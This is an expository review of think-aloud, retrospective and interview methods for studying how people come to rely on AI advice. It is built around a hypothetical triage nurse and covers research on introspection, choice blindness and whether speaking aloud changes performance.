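# Think-aloud studies of how people decide to rely on AI teammates, and what they can show about reliance

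## Verbal reports, AI teammates and reliance

In a think-aloud study, people speak their thoughts while they work on a task, and researchers treat the recording as evidence of how the participants reached their answers. Psychologists have used the method with chess players choosing a move and with students multiplying in their heads. Researchers who study human-AI interaction now use it to learn why people follow, adapt or reject an AI system's advice. They often add an interview and a log, a timestamped computer record of what each participant saw, chose and changed.

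### One decision, three records

A made-up case will illustrate the definitions. A triage nurse reads a referral letter about a 58-year-old man, a smoker, who has had burning chest pain for two weeks, worse after meals. She has to mark the letter urgent or routine, and she marks it routine with 60 percent confidence. An AI system then displays the advice "urgent". Nineteen seconds later, she changes her answer to urgent. She works through thirty letters this way while saying her thoughts aloud, and at the end a researcher asks her how she used the AI.

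The log has one line for this letter: first choice routine, confidence 60, advice urgent, final choice urgent, with a time beside each. This establishes the order of events without relying on the nurse's memory. Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis*, count this among the main merits of logs, which record what people did rather than what they recall doing. They also point out that logs don't record intent, attention or belief. For example, someone who leaves a page of web search results without clicking may have found nothing useful, or may have read the answer on the page itself. The nurse's nineteen seconds are ambiguous in the same way. She may have reread the letter, thought back over the AI's earlier advice, or looked out of the window. The log can show that the screen displayed the advice, if someone thought to log the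 display, but not that she read it.

The transcript for the same letter reads: "Fifty-eight... after meals, so reflux, probably. Routine. Urgent, it says. Hm. Smokes. He smokes, okay. Urgent, then." It shows that the nurse mentioned the smoking after she saw the AI's advice, which the log could not record. But she never said that the AI's advice made her go back to the letter, and she may have noticed the smoking on her first reading without mentioning it. Such gaps are normal. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998), the two psychologists most responsible for the modern think-aloud method, describe this kind of speech as mostly unfinished sentences and phrases, and often a rather incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind a performance. The transcript also exists only because somebody asked the nurse to talk, and talking may have changed what she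 did.

In the interview she says, "I mostly went by my own reading. The AI was a sort of second check." Her answer covers all thirty letters and shows what she thought the AI was for, which is hard to get from the log or the transcript. But it isn't tied to this particular letter, which she may have forgotten by then. Her answer could be a fair description of how she handled twenty-nine letters and still be wrong about the one where she switched.

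### Kinds of verbal report

*Think-aloud*, or concurrent verbal report, means speaking one's thoughts while doing a task, without having to explain them. Ericsson and Simon tell participants to keep their attention on the task and only voice what comes to mind. This instruction follows from their theory, set out earlier in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), that people can voice the information they are attending to in short-term memory. They recommend some practice first, for instance on 24 × 36, where a good report consists of fragments like "carry the 2" and "let's see". If a researcher interrupts a nurse to ask "why urgent?", the nurse has to compose a justification for a listener, which is no longer a think-aloud report.

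A *retrospective report* is an account of one's thoughts given after the decision or after the task. The researcher might let the nurse finish each letter in silence and then ask what went through her mind. This leaves her attention free while she decides, but the report depends on memory, and Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues (2008) warn in *Uncovering cognitive processes* that such reports often contain omissions and fabrications. *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, an article on thinking aloud in cross-cultural psychology, points out that the term "verbal protocol" covers both kinds of report, so a reader who finds it in a methods section has to check when the participants spoke.

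*Cued recall* is a retrospective report given while watching a replay or record of one's own session. In *Uncovering the problem-solving process*, Van Gog, Paas and colleagues (2005) had people find faults in electrical circuits on a computer, then showed them the task again with their own eye fixations, mouse movements and keystrokes overlaid. With a replay like this, the nurse would see whether her gaze returned to the letter after the advice appeared, and would say what she had been thinking at that point. She would still be relying on memory, but would have much less to reconstruct.

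In a *post-task interview*, researchers question participants after they have made all their decisions. Researchers can ask what participants remember thinking, but the answers may also include opinions, general strategies and guesses about what they would have done. Researchers can usually combine interviews with other methods. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), four people thought aloud while writing with AI suggestions available. The researchers recorded their screens and voices, then asked how each person had decided to adopt or reject the AI's phrasing, structure or ideas.

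### Trust, reliance and agreement

If the nurse had told the interviewer "I trust it", she would have reported an attitude. Researchers in this field mostly use the definition of *trust* from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004): the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They usually measure it by asking people, often with a rating scale. *Reliance* is behaviour, in which the AI's output changes or replaces the person's own decision.

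Lee and See place several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

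Researchers do not always separate trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments on AI explanations that both set out to measure trust. One used the percentage of cases in which people followed the AI, and the other used a score on a survey scale. Scharowski and colleagues warn that a questionnaire alone can lead researchers to assume reliance that did not occur, and that a count of followed advice can lead them to infer trust that participants did not feel. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, likewise observes that many studies define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. In a think-aloud study, the remark "It's usually right", made while working on a letter, is evidence of trust, but it does not show whether the nurse relied on the AI for that letter.

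*Agreement* is a final decision that matches the AI's, whether or not the AI caused it. The nurse's final decision matched the AI's, and since she had first marked the letter routine, there is some reason to think the advice influenced her. If she had marked it urgent from the start and kept that answer after the AI also said urgent, the log would still show a match, but she would have made the same decision without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases from its reliance measures because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. When the advice appears together with the letter, there is no first choice to compare, so every match is ambiguous.

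*Overreliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Older research on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997. If "urgent" is the right answer for the man with chest pain, the possible log lines fall into these categories.

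| Nurse's first choice | AI's advice | Final choice | What the log supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Urgent | Urgent | A switch to right advice, the usual sign of reliance |
| Routine | Urgent | Routine | Underreliance |
| Urgent | Routine | Routine | Overreliance |
| Urgent | Routine | Urgent | Rejection of wrong advice |
| Urgent | Urgent | Urgent | Agreement, with reliance unknown |
| Routine | Routine | Routine | Agreement on a wrong answer, which researchers classify differently |

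Definitions of overreliance differ on the case in the bottom row. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view that counts it as overreliance, because the person ended up with the AI's mistake, and a newer view that gives it no label, because the person had already made that mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) defines overreliance narrowly, as happening only when someone who was right adopts wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes inappropriate *delegation*, where delegation means letting the AI act or answer without seeing its output first. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical behaviour, so a reader should check which definition each one uses before comparing them.

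Even the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look, with or without advice. In the rows with agreement, the AI may still influence the nurse in another way. Her confidence could jump from 60 to 95 percent once the AI agrees with her, or she could stop reading. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) mentions a related risk, that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion. A log of choices would not show any of these effects, because her choice on the letter would stay the same.

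### What counts as an AI teammate

People disagree about whether the nurse's AI, which displays one word and waits, counts as a teammate. In this report, the term covers any AI system that advises a person or acts beside them towards a shared goal, including both this one and a system that flies part of a mission.

The National Academies committee set a stricter standard. It listed roles for AI from decision-support tool to assistant, collaborator, coach and mediator, but held that a true team member must work interdependently with the others and have some autonomy. By this standard, a soldier's helmet and map are not teammates, even though the soldier depends on them. The committee was responding to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who objects to calling AI a teammate at all. He argues that the term may mislead users about what a system can do, and that words like "supertool" make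 it clearer that the human is in control. The committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of good teammates, but thought the standard worth having. It also denied that calling a system a teammate gives it equal authority or responsibility. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) says that to work interdependently with a machine, people must be able to observe what it is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it, but that researchers still disagree over whether meeting these requirements makes it a teammate.

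Experimenters have used the word "team" loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments whose titles or keywords mention human-AI teams. They call their largest group, with 18 experiments, "AI Assistant". In this group, the AI and one person take turns, and only the person may make the final decision. In one such experiment, people estimated the price of a house, saw the AI's estimate and then adjusted their own. A simulated reconnaissance flight is very different, because a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator all depend on one another throughout. Conversational systems fall somewhere between these two. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes them as able to elaborate, answer objections, compare alternatives and restate their position over many turns.

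The differences matter because reliance takes a different form in each case. On the nurse's screen, each letter has one piece of advice and one answer. In a conversation, the AI may change someone's view gradually, with no single moment of acceptance. When an AI teammate takes actions, a person can rely on it by choosing not to step in, and a log may not record that decision.

Most think-aloud evidence about reliance concerns advisers, which fits the wider field. Hughes and Habli found the AI in an advising role in 32 of their 54 experiments, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes most research on AI-assisted decisions as a single exchange in which the user accepts or overrides a prediction. Neither looked specifically at think-aloud studies. Advisers are also more practical to study with think-aloud methods, because an adviser on a screen waits while the participant talks. Van Gog and colleagues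 note that concurrent reports are hard to collect when a task is mentally demanding or includes sound, and a teammate that moves or speaks during the task is likely to add mental demand, sound or both.

### Why researchers turned to verbal reports

For years, experiments on AI advice measured outcomes, such as how accurate people were and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, noted that these measures had shown that people follow wrong advice, sometimes more often when the AI explains itself, but had left several possible reasons open. People may not engage with the explanation at all, they may engage just enough to judge that checking it would take more effort than it is worth, or they may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system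 is competent. In each case the log would show the same accepted wrong answer, but designers would need a different remedy: slowing people down, making explanations easier to check, or preventing explanations from creating unwarranted trust. Chen and colleagues chose think-aloud over interviews about past experience because they wanted to follow the decision as it happened.

The nurse's letter is a small example of the same ambiguity. The AI's advice may have led her to reread the letter, notice the smoking and reconsider the case. Or she may have already deferred to the AI and then found the smoking as a reason to agree. Both count as reliance, since the advice changed her decision. But if the AI were wrong and nothing in the letter supported its advice, she would probably keep her own answer if she reread the letter and judged for herself, whereas she would switch if she deferred.

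## What people can and cannot report about their decisions

The simplest way to find out whether the nurse reread the letter or just deferred to the AI is to ask her. Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about how far to trust such answers, and two articles in *Psychological Review* still frame the debate. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain their own behaviour much as a stranger would, by picking a plausible cause. Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people's reports are sound evidence if researchers ask for thoughts the person actually had, and ask soon enough. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a nurse can report her thoughts accurately and still be mistaken about what made her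 switch.

### Saying what is already in mind

Ericsson and Simon treat speech as a measuring instrument. Just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rough theory of how a balance works, they wanted a theory of where the words in spoken reports come from and which information can reach them. They treat a participant's words as behaviour, like a response time or an eye movement, and don't assume that she describes her thinking correctly. The researcher has to work out what kind of thinking would have produced those words.

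Their theory starts from a standard model of memory. Long-term memory has a large capacity but is slow to search. Short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to (they suggest four), though one item can be a whole familiar pattern, such as a word or a known illness. New items push out old ones. Some items leave a lasting trace in long-term memory, but building a trace of something new takes eight to ten seconds. Anything a person says about her thinking has to draw on these two stores. She can most easily report what she is attending to now, and she can sometimes retrieve what she attended to a few minutes ago. If she never attended to something, she has no memory of it and can only guess.

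People can report the thoughts they attend to while deciding, but not the recognition that links one thought to the next. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report intermediate steps, such as carrying a 3 and getting 315, whereas if she adds 3 and 4 she can report only the numbers and the answer, because she knows it by heart. Ericsson and Simon expect reports to go no finer than steps of a second or two. When the nurse says "after meals, so reflux, probably", she is reporting a phrase she noticed in the letter and a diagnosis. The recognition that links them may take a tenth of a second, and she can't describe it any more than she can describe how she recognises her sister's face.

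Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much work a person must do to voice a thought. At Level 1, the thought is already in words, and she only has to say it aloud. At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as an image, and she has to put it into words. At Level 3, the instruction requires her to do further thinking. For example, a driver asked to report every hazard must keep checking whether what she sees counts as one, and a nurse asked to give her reasons must come up with some.

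From this they predict that speaking at Level 1 changes neither the course nor the speed of thinking, that Level 2 may slow it down, and that Level 3 can change its course. In one experiment they review, Karpf had 40 people think aloud and 20 work silently on puzzles about which feature of a pair of letters mattered, such as size or colour. The talkers solved as many puzzles as the silent group but took about 50 percent longer, as expected when people have to put pictures into words. Russo and colleagues later found tasks in which speaking also changed accuracy.

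### Why asking for reasons adds new thinking

People who think aloud rarely give reasons unless asked. Ericsson and Simon take this as a sign that people often have no reason in mind to report, and must stop and work one out if they have to give one. In Gagné and Smith's study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from peg to peg, participants who had to state a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and later did much better on a harder one. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment and added a group who gave their reasons silently. That group improved just as much, so the benefit came from working out reasons and had little to do with talking.

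A study closer to triage had clinical psychologists judge patients' test profiles on two occasions. On the second, some had to talk while an experimenter asked for more explanation wherever a profile seemed to need it. They took two or three times as long as they had in silence. Their first judgements also predicted their second ones less well than in the group that worked silently both times, which suggests they had begun to weigh the information differently.

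If a researcher asks the nurse "why urgent?" after each letter, she will probably start looking through the letters for features that justify her answer. Sometimes she'll find none and change her mind. The transcript would then contain a careful check of the AI's advice that was caused by the researcher's question.

### What practice takes out of the transcript

As people repeat a task, its steps become automatic. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program. The compiled program runs perhaps ten times faster, but a person can no longer read its intermediate results. An expert may therefore have less to say than a novice doing the same job. In an experiment by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams that all followed one simple letter pattern. They came to favour solutions that fitted the pattern but didn't report noticing it. When the pattern was more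 complicated, people did notice it.

Participants also tend to stop talking when a task is hard enough to take up all their attention, and a thought that leads straight to an action may be gone before they can voice it. A silence in the transcript can therefore mean several things. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who held that a protocol (the record of what someone said) is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out.

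During the first few of thirty letters, the nurse may say a good deal about whether the AI makes sense. By the twenty-fifth she may glance at its advice and accept it from habit, so the transcript would show less of her thinking just as her reliance became settled. An interview won't necessarily recover what is missing. According to Ericsson and Simon, people can answer a general question like "How did you do these tasks?" in several ways. The nurse might recall a procedure she knowingly followed, generalise from two or three letters she remembers, or work through an example in her head and describe that. She might also describe how a competent nurse ought to do it. If she says "I mostly went by my own reading", neither she nor the interviewer can easily tell which of these she did.

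When people state a specific thought close to the moment they act on it, their words and actions match very well. Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule and then sort a card, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. Schwartz asked people for the reason behind each placement and found 2 inconsistent answers in 1,962. These are easy tests, because the tasks consisted of forming rules and people have little reason to break a rule they have just stated. Still, the results show that spoken thoughts are related to behaviour.

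### The case against people's explanations

Nisbett and Wilson studied a different kind of report. To test whether people can identify what influenced them, they compared people's explanations with effects measured across a whole group. In a shop, under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. The researchers found this effect by accident, after trying without success to vary the smell of the garments. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

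Forgetting can't explain all such failures. In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of expected answers such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. The students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the pairs might have had an effect, about a third agreed. Their agreement is weak evidence that they had noticed the effect, because for some words far more people claimed to have been influenced than the pairs could have influenced.

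Nisbett and Wilson also draw on a 1931 experiment by Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Some participants had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

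People can also overestimate how much something influenced them. Of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, 55 percent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, though it had no detectable effect. Another 60 students estimated how people behave on average in three experiments, some after learning how one particular person had behaved. Those who had learned this reported relying on it moderately in every case, whether it had changed their estimates a lot or not at all. A nurse who sees an AI's risk estimate before making her own is in much the same situation.

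People may not notice that they have changed their minds. Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on busing children to integrate schools, then had them discuss it in groups with a student who was secretly working for the researchers and had rehearsed his arguments. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. When asked to recall their original opinions, which they knew the researchers had on file, these students remembered having opposed busing all along. None said that the discussion had changed their view. Because the log records the nurse's first answer, a researcher needn't rely on her memory of it.

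Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, using ideas they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking inward. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The application came in several versions, which differed in five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated her and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed from one-line summaries how each fact would affect the ratings.

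The readers' accounts of how the facts affected their judgements of the applicant's intelligence correlated 0.94 with the true effects, slightly below the guessers' 0.98. Their accounts were much less accurate for how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the guessers did about as badly. The readers agreed closely with the guessers on all four judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common sense, which happens to be right about intelligence. They proposed that a correct explanation should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

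Nisbett and Wilson note that clinicians and stockbrokers can describe fairly well how they weigh the facts of a case, but that they were also taught how to weigh them. If the nurse says she marked the man urgent because he smokes and has chest pain, she may be reciting the triage guidelines. Beside those facts, a single word on a screen doesn't seem like a good reason for a clinical judgement, so she could easily overlook it even if it tipped her decision.

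### A thought and a cause

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of these results but disputed what they showed. They noted that even Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know well what they are attending to, what they feel, what they think of something, what they plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking. Short-term memory holds nearly all of these. Researchers got wrong answers because they asked about other things, often too late, and in words that made it easy to answer without remembering anything.

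The difference is clearest in an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, in which participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. The experimenter had first given some of them a placebo and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. These participants tolerated four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for symptoms that came from the shocks. Asked why he had taken more than average, a typical participant supposed that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. He had no way of knowing, because the question was about a difference between two groups and he had been in only one of them. Asked whether he had thought about the pill during the shocks, he said he had been too worried about the shocks to do so. That second answer may well have been true, because he could report his thoughts accurately without knowing that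 the pill had affected him.

Something caused a decision if the decision would have been different without it. People can't observe what they would have decided otherwise, so introspection alone can't show what caused a decision, however honest or attentive they are. A stocking shopper who said "these feel smoother" may have been reporting a real impression. Perhaps the position of the stockings created that impression, which then led to the choice.

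*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. It also objects to the comparison with outside observers. This objection is strong, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Someone who watches a man stub his toe can explain his shout as accurately as he can, even though only the man felt the pain.

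Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded some of this. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that another factor might often have mattered more to a participant than the one under study. The shop survey's averages show only that position swayed some people, not which ones, and a shopper who would have picked the same pair anywhere on the table was right to deny that position had influenced the choice.

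### Reasons for choices nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's article, but no programme of experiments had carried it forward. They had already found a way to identify mistaken explanations in individuals rather than groups. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid them the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked why they had chosen it. On three of each participant's fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card, so that the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

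Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Even those who could look for as long as they liked at two quite different faces noticed no more than 27 percent of the swaps. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the overall total to at most 26 percent. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Johansson later told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

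People who missed the swap readily explained why they had preferred the face in the photo they were holding. Some pointed to a feature that only this face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, praising a smile while looking at a solemn face, so they had kept some memory of the real decision. Three raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those from ordinary trials.

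These results show that a fluent, detailed, confident explanation is no more likely to be true than a vague one. Nothing is at stake in choosing a face, so they don't show that a nurse would fail to notice if somebody swapped her triage decisions. But they do expose a risk in interviews and cued recall. If a researcher shows the nurse the letter with its final label and asks "why did you mark this one urgent?", she can build an answer from the letter and the label, whether or not she remembers deciding.

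### When people do know what they weighed

More recent work suggests that people know more about how they decide than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic noise. Afterwards they said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Only about 40 percent of participants added up all the attributes in proportion to their importance, as older studies had assumed everybody does. Many used shortcuts, such as deciding on size alone. The researchers allowed for these shortcuts in their models so that they would not count an accurate report as wrong because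 the model was wrong.

The correlation between each person's stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Weights were easy to report for people who looked at only one attribute, but without those people the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 percent got it entirely right, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing.

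Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed one participant's choices to another person and paid that observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, although nobody paid them for accuracy. Their reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' guesses did for homes, and five times as much for films. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only guess at their own reasons, though the researchers admit that private knowledge of one's own tastes could explain part of the advantage. They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44.

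Individuals varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as introspective were no more accurate than the rest. Other studies have found weaker agreement between stated and revealed weights. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, puts the usual correlation at 0.40 to 0.70. Farber (2026) compared what 471 people ranked at the top with what their food choices implied, and found that only 12.9 percent matched. Some of that mismatch may come from errors in the estimates, because Farber used 27 choices per person, while Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 to estimate an individual's weights well.

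The experiments also differ in the influences they tested. Someone choosing a flat deliberately weighs size against traffic noise, with both listed in a table, whereas people don't deliberately favour stockings for being at the right-hand end of a row. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Together, the experiments suggest that people can report influences they weigh on purpose but often miss others.

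AI advice can affect a nurse's decision in ways she can report and in ways she may not be able to. She may weigh it as one more fact about the patient, alongside the smoking and the timing of the pain, and then she may know roughly how much it counted. The advice may also make the symptoms that fit it stand out, or make her uneasy about disagreeing. Morris and colleagues studied homes and films, so their figures can't be applied to AI advice without a new experiment.

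### Three statements about one AI decision

Suppose the nurse says three things about the letter she switched: "I noticed the AI said urgent", "I was unsure" and "the AI did not influence me". Some of these remarks are much more credible than others.

The remark about noticing is the most credible, because it reports something she attended to and the log can confirm that the word was on the screen. It is best made at the time, as with "Urgent, it says," because after thirty similar letters she could easily confuse this one with another. Her silence about the advice doesn't show that she missed it, since she may have read it too quickly to comment. Even if she noticed the advice, she may not have used it.

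"I was unsure" is also a report of her own state, and even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own feelings and evaluations better than an observer does. The report's value depends heavily on when she makes it. If she says it before the advice appears, it fits with her confidence rating of 60 percent and describes doubts that the AI cannot have caused. If she says it after seeing "urgent", the disagreement may have created the doubt. In an interview, she might infer that she was unsure from knowing that she changed her answer, much as the students in the busing study revised their memories of their earlier opinions to fit their new ones. If she says "I was unsure, so I went with the AI", only the first half reports a state, and "so" adds a claim about what caused her choice.

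The nurse's claim that "The AI did not influence me" deserves the least belief. The log is evidence against it, since she switched nineteen seconds after the advice appeared. The closest parallel is Latané and Darley's research on bystanders, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. People were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but however tactfully or bluntly the researchers asked, participants always said that the other people had made no difference. The nurse may be sincere too. She may mean that she doesn't remember thinking about the AI as she decided, or that she had a medical reason for her answer. Either could be true even if the advice changed what she did.

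Her denial would be easier to accept if she had marked the letter urgent before the AI agreed, but most of the evidence would then come from her recorded first answer. An admission of influence needs checking too, as the students who blamed the power saw show. To find out whether the advice has an effect, researchers can show it for some letters, chosen at random, withhold it for the rest, and compare the decisions. This measures the average effect, but can't establish for certain what would have happened with a particular letter.

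People often mix the kinds of report. If the nurse says "it made me look again, and then I saw he smokes", a researcher can have some trust that she looked again and saw the word, particularly if she mentioned the smoking at the time. But she is in little better position than the researcher to say whether she would have stayed with "routine" if the letter had not mentioned smoking, because that is a question about causes.

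## Whether thinking aloud changes how people use AI advice

The nurse said all of this after a researcher asked her to think aloud. If talking makes her read the letters more carefully, or leaves her less attention for them, it changes her decisions. The log would then record how she uses the AI while talking, which may differ from how she uses it on an ordinary shift. Ericsson and Simon predicted that people who merely voice their thoughts may work more slowly but will otherwise perform the same. Psychologists have often tested that prediction on puzzles and arithmetic, but hardly ever on how people use advice.

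### Four tasks, spoken and silent

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) reports one of the more careful tests. The researchers gave 24 students four kinds of problem. In one, students rearranged five letters, such as GORRI, into a word. In another, they had to choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, such as a 54 percent chance of winning 4.30 dollars (worth 2.32 on average) over a 32 percent chance of winning 6.90 (worth 2.21). Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, speaking should be harmless in both tasks, because people already hold the letters and numbers in a form they can say. The other two tasks looked riskier. Adding three three-digit numbers in one's head puts a heavy load on short-term memory, and thinking aloud during Raven's matrices, in which people pick the figure that completes a pattern, requires them to put pictures into words.

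Each student did all four tasks in separate sessions, doing one in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two in silence with a report after each problem. They first practised every way of reporting in a training session. The table compares thinking aloud with silence. The times are for problems the students solved correctly.

| Task | Expected effect of speaking on accuracy | Change in accuracy | Time per problem, silent and speaking |
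|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | None | No significant change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Gambles | None | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Mental addition | Possible harm | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Possible change | No significant change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

People who thought aloud were slower in every task, though the difference was statistically significant only for anagrams (44 percent) and gambles (22 percent). The changes in accuracy are a bigger problem for the theory, which implied that speaking was likely to affect performance on Raven's matrices but not on gambles. Speaking changed accuracy on gambles a great deal, and Raven's matrices were the only task in which neither accuracy nor time changed significantly.

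Russo and colleagues offered explanations that they called speculative. Multiplying probabilities by payoffs is tedious, and people often take shortcuts that reduce their accuracy. With an experimenter listening, the students may have done the multiplication properly. Similarly, in an experiment by Tetlock and Kim, people who expected to answer publicly for their predictions about other people's personalities thought in more complex ways and predicted better. In the addition task, speaking may have used up attention that the students needed to keep their running totals.

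Each accuracy figure comes from only six students with 45 problems each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But nobody could have predicted from the theory alone which two tasks would be affected. Russo and colleagues therefore advised researchers to include a silent control group and compare its accuracy and speed with those of the people thinking aloud.

### Asking afterwards instead

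Researchers could try to avoid these effects by letting people work in silence and asking for their thoughts after each problem. Russo and colleagues tested three versions of this method. When students had only their own answers in front of them, they seem to have forgotten much of their thinking. They made 4.6 statements per Raven's problem, against 17.7 from students who had spoken while solving. In the addition task, reports of early steps fell by 82 percent and reports of final steps by 30 percent. A nurse reporting from memory would probably forget an early thought, such as "after meals", before a later one, such as "reflux".

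Other students saw the original problem again while they reported. They made 13.3 statements per addition problem, compared with 10.1 from students who had talked while adding. Russo and colleagues took this as a sign of fabrication, since students who can see a sum can solve it again and describe the new steps as if remembering them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because students who were busy adding may have had thoughts they had no time to voice. The third version added a replay of the student's eye movements and produced far more statements than showing the answer alone. But students were asked to explain why they had looked where they did, which encourages theorising, and Russo and colleagues told readers to be sceptical of those reports.

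Reporting afterwards didn't guarantee natural behaviour either. In several of these conditions, accuracy differed from the silent control even though the students had solved the problems silently. They knew they would have to report, so they may have tried harder or memorised a few steps to have something to say. Telling the nurse in advance that she'll have to account for her decisions could affect her in the same way.

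### The average over 94 studies

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people reporting their thoughts during a task with a matching silent condition. Simply thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −0.03, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. This held after they allowed for whether tasks were mainly visual. People asked to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those in the silent condition. All the procedures tended to slow people down.

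Ericsson was testing his own theory here, but the result fits most of the individual studies. It also fits Russo's data better than it may seem, because the average difference between speaking and silence across those four tasks was not significant. A gain in one task and a loss in another can cancel out. Fox and colleagues give good reason to expect little change in a typical task, but a researcher needs to know whether thinking aloud has an effect in the particular task being studied.

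Later experiments mostly agree with the average. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had people play the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to a control group with no instruction to speak. On the same problems, the control group solved 53 percent and speakers solved 49 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Speakers also took longer, at 125 seconds against 118, and some may have run out of time because each problem had a three-minute limit. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking didn't change how people searched for answers. However, the researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 spoken trials because the person had said nothing relevant, and they had no way to filter the control group similarly.

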